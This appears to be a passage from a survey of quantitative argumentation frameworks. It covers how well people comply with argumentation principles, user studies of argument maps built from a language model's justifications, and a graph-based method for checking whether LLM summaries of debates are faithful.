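| Principle | Compliance in the four groups (%) | Expected from random ratings (%) |
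|---|---|---|
| Simple reinstatement | 10.3 to 16.5 | 16 |
| Void precedence | 44.4 to 69.8 | 24 |

The last column shows how many of the 125 possible sets of ratings satisfy each principle. People's ratings satisfied simple reinstatement no more often than random ratings would, and neither the graph nor the content made a significant difference. They satisfied void precedence much more often, though less often in the version about water, where people rated B higher.

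This seems to count against explanations that rely on defence, such as "d attacks the conclusion, but f weakens d". However, participants may have thought A weak from the start, because it was a claim with no reason given. If A has a base score of 0.2 and the others have 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, so a participant who rated A lowest would agree with DF-QuAD. A better test for QBAFs would first have people rate each argument on its own, then use those ratings as base scores.

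Training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The Belgrade students had a tutorial, whereas the online participants spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole questionnaire. The second of two experiments in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) fits this explanation. Graphs again improved compliance with the principles tested in 2022, but not with newly added ones such as simple reinstatement. A brief tutorial significantly improved performance on several principles, and people who saw no graph did better if they drew one themselves. An interface for untrained users should therefore probably explain what an attack on an attacker does as well as draw it.

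Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, compared QE's results with people's preferences over 64 possible Israeli–Palestinian peace agreements. They took the strengths of arguments about eight clauses from an analysis of a survey of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, then ranked the agreements by final strength. The rank correlation with the respondents' own preferences was 0.45, which is moderate agreement, though both rankings came from the same survey. QE's ranking also put 63 agreements above the status quo, compared with 56 in the respondents' ranking. Its precision was 0.873, slightly below the 0.875 it would have had if it had put all 64 above the status quo.

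Part of the difficulty is that "strength" has several meanings. Prakken distinguishes logical, dialectical and rhetorical aspects of argument strength, and argues that anyone who proposes or tests a gradual semantics must say which aspect it models. Participants who rate an argument as "strong" may mean that it is well reasoned, that it withstands objections, or that it would persuade people. A final strength is closest to the second of these, but readers may take it for either of the others if an explanation just calls it "strength".

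### Argument maps tested on 204 people

Few studies have tested whether people understand contributions, dispute trees or dialogues drawn from a QBAF. Čyras and colleagues left user studies of their trees to future work. Yin and colleagues planned experiments to make their scores more human-friendly. They expected what counts as human-friendly to depend on the person, their expertise and the application.

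The best evidence comes from research on a related question, whether a map of a language model's reasons helps people more than the same reasons in text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 justify answers it was given in the form of argument maps, with supports and objections in different colours. Users could expand or collapse branches and hover over a node to read its full wording. The comparison group read the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

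The 204 participants each worked on either verbal problems, such as deducing an order from clues, or visual ones, where they completed a pattern of shapes. In each of 15 trials, they gave an answer, saw a justification and then gave a final answer. Five of the justifications argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the effect of seeing a map instead of text. The first four rows are in percentage points and the last two are in points on a rating scale.

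| Outcome | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | −14.4 | not significant |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a correct answer | not significant | +18.6 |
| Accepted or rejected appropriately, all trials | not significant | −16.5 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Perceived effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

Each participant saw five faulty justifications, so a drop of 14.4 points means that they followed about 0.7 fewer wrong answers on average. The benefit came entirely from the hard verbal questions, where the drop was 19.9 points. It also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but with maps these people also became more likely than others to reject correct answers.

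On visual problems, people found the maps more engaging and helpful than text but made worse decisions with them. They spent 28 seconds on each problem with maps and 37 with text, although they rated the maps as more demanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. On both kinds of problem, people made better decisions with the format they were less satisfied with, so choosing a format by satisfaction ratings would have meant choosing the worse one.

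It is unclear how far this applies to computed strengths, because the maps contained none. In the earlier sessions with ten people, participants had asked to see how strong the reasoning was, but the final maps showed only the direction of each relation. The language model also wrote each justification for an answer chosen in advance, so a map did not record how anyone had reached that answer. The maps of wrong answers often contained false evidence or a faulty inference that a careful reader could spot. A QBAF with weak arguments may contain similar faults, and a map could help people find them, but a misleading contribution is harder to catch because the number itself may be correct.

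### Checking prose against a graph

A language model can turn any graph into fluent prose, but nothing ensures that the prose matches the graph. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check. The method tests whether a summary represents a debate correctly, which is the other common meaning of "faithful", but it also suits explanations.

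The numbered provisions of a proposal before the European Parliament serve as topic arguments, each with a base score of 0.5. A language model identifies which statements in the debate support or attack the provisions or one another. These statements have a base score of 0.2, and DF-QuAD computes each provision's final strength. Applying the same procedure to a summary of the debate gives a second graph with the same provisions, so the two graphs can be compared.

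Cunningham and colleagues use five measures:

- the share of statements connected to any provision
- the balance between the number of statements for and against a provision
- whether a provision is acceptable in both graphs under a semantics of Dung's type
- whether its strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both
- whether the two strengths are within 0.1 of each other

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each summarised two debates. Depending on the summary, only 19 to 53 per cent of the provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5, and 0 to 52 per cent stayed within 0.1. Scores on a standard measure of similarity in meaning did not reflect these differences, ranging only from 0.82 to 0.84 across the four summaries.

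One provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. It had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary contained three statements for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's contained five for and six against. Someone who read only Haiku's summary would think almost everybody agreed. The method shows which objections are missing, so an editor could put them back.

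Some of the mismatch may come from the graphs and not from the summaries. Haiku also built the graphs, and it classified only 68 per cent of test pairs correctly, while human coders agreed with each other on 77 per cent. DF-QuAD also distorts the scores, because many attackers and many supporters nearly cancel out. If 30 statements of strength 0.2 support a provision and 10 attack it, the provision ends at 0.55. A summary that kept three supporters and one attacker would preserve the proportions, but the provision would end at 0.64. Long debates therefore tend to look more evenly balanced than short summaries of them. This effect is too small to explain a strength of 0.89, but it could push other provisions outside the margin of 0.1.

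Checking an explanation of a QBAF should be easier, since the original graph is known and only the text has to be converted into one. A checker can confirm that every reason in the text exists in the graph and works in the stated direction, then recompute the topic argument's strength from those reasons alone. The dialogue about *The Post* would pass, because acting, one actor and writing, with their actual base scores, give a rating of about 0.83, close to the real 0.848. But the two ratings are close mainly because the film starts at 0.79, so a checker should also compare the order and emphasis of the reasons with their contributions. Cunningham and colleagues have yet to test whether people find summaries faithful when they score well on these measures.

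### Guarantees without understanding, and the reverse

There is good reason to worry that readers will misread the scores, which some would say makes formal guarantees worth little. Even specialists can mistake a slope for a share of the result, as Yin and colleagues did when they explained the low score in the fraud graph by comparing average slopes. A reader who takes a correct slope of −0.21 to mean that the writing lowered the film's rating by a fifth is wrong, and the theorem about local faithfulness does not prevent this mistake.

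Others would reply that understanding an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false. The structure-only dialogue remains just as clear when the base scores change and its emphasis becomes wrong. A reader who understands it perfectly is then worse off than one who gives up halfway. The visual problems in Wang and colleagues' study also show that people can feel better informed while making worse decisions.

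Both sides are right about the failure they describe, but the two failures need different repairs. If people misread a slope, a designer can relabel it, replace it with a removal contribution, or add a short tutorial. Better presentation can't make a false explanation true, and clearer writing makes it more persuasive. Designers should therefore put faithfulness first, provided they then test the explanation on the people who will use it.

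Tests of whether people understand an explanation are unusually easy to mark for argument graphs, because the correct answers can be computed. Researchers could show people an explanation and ask how the strength of the topic argument would change if a particular argument disappeared or became slightly stronger. For *The Post*, they might ask whether the rating would rise a little or a lot if nobody had criticised the writing. It would rise a little, from 0.848 to 0.852.
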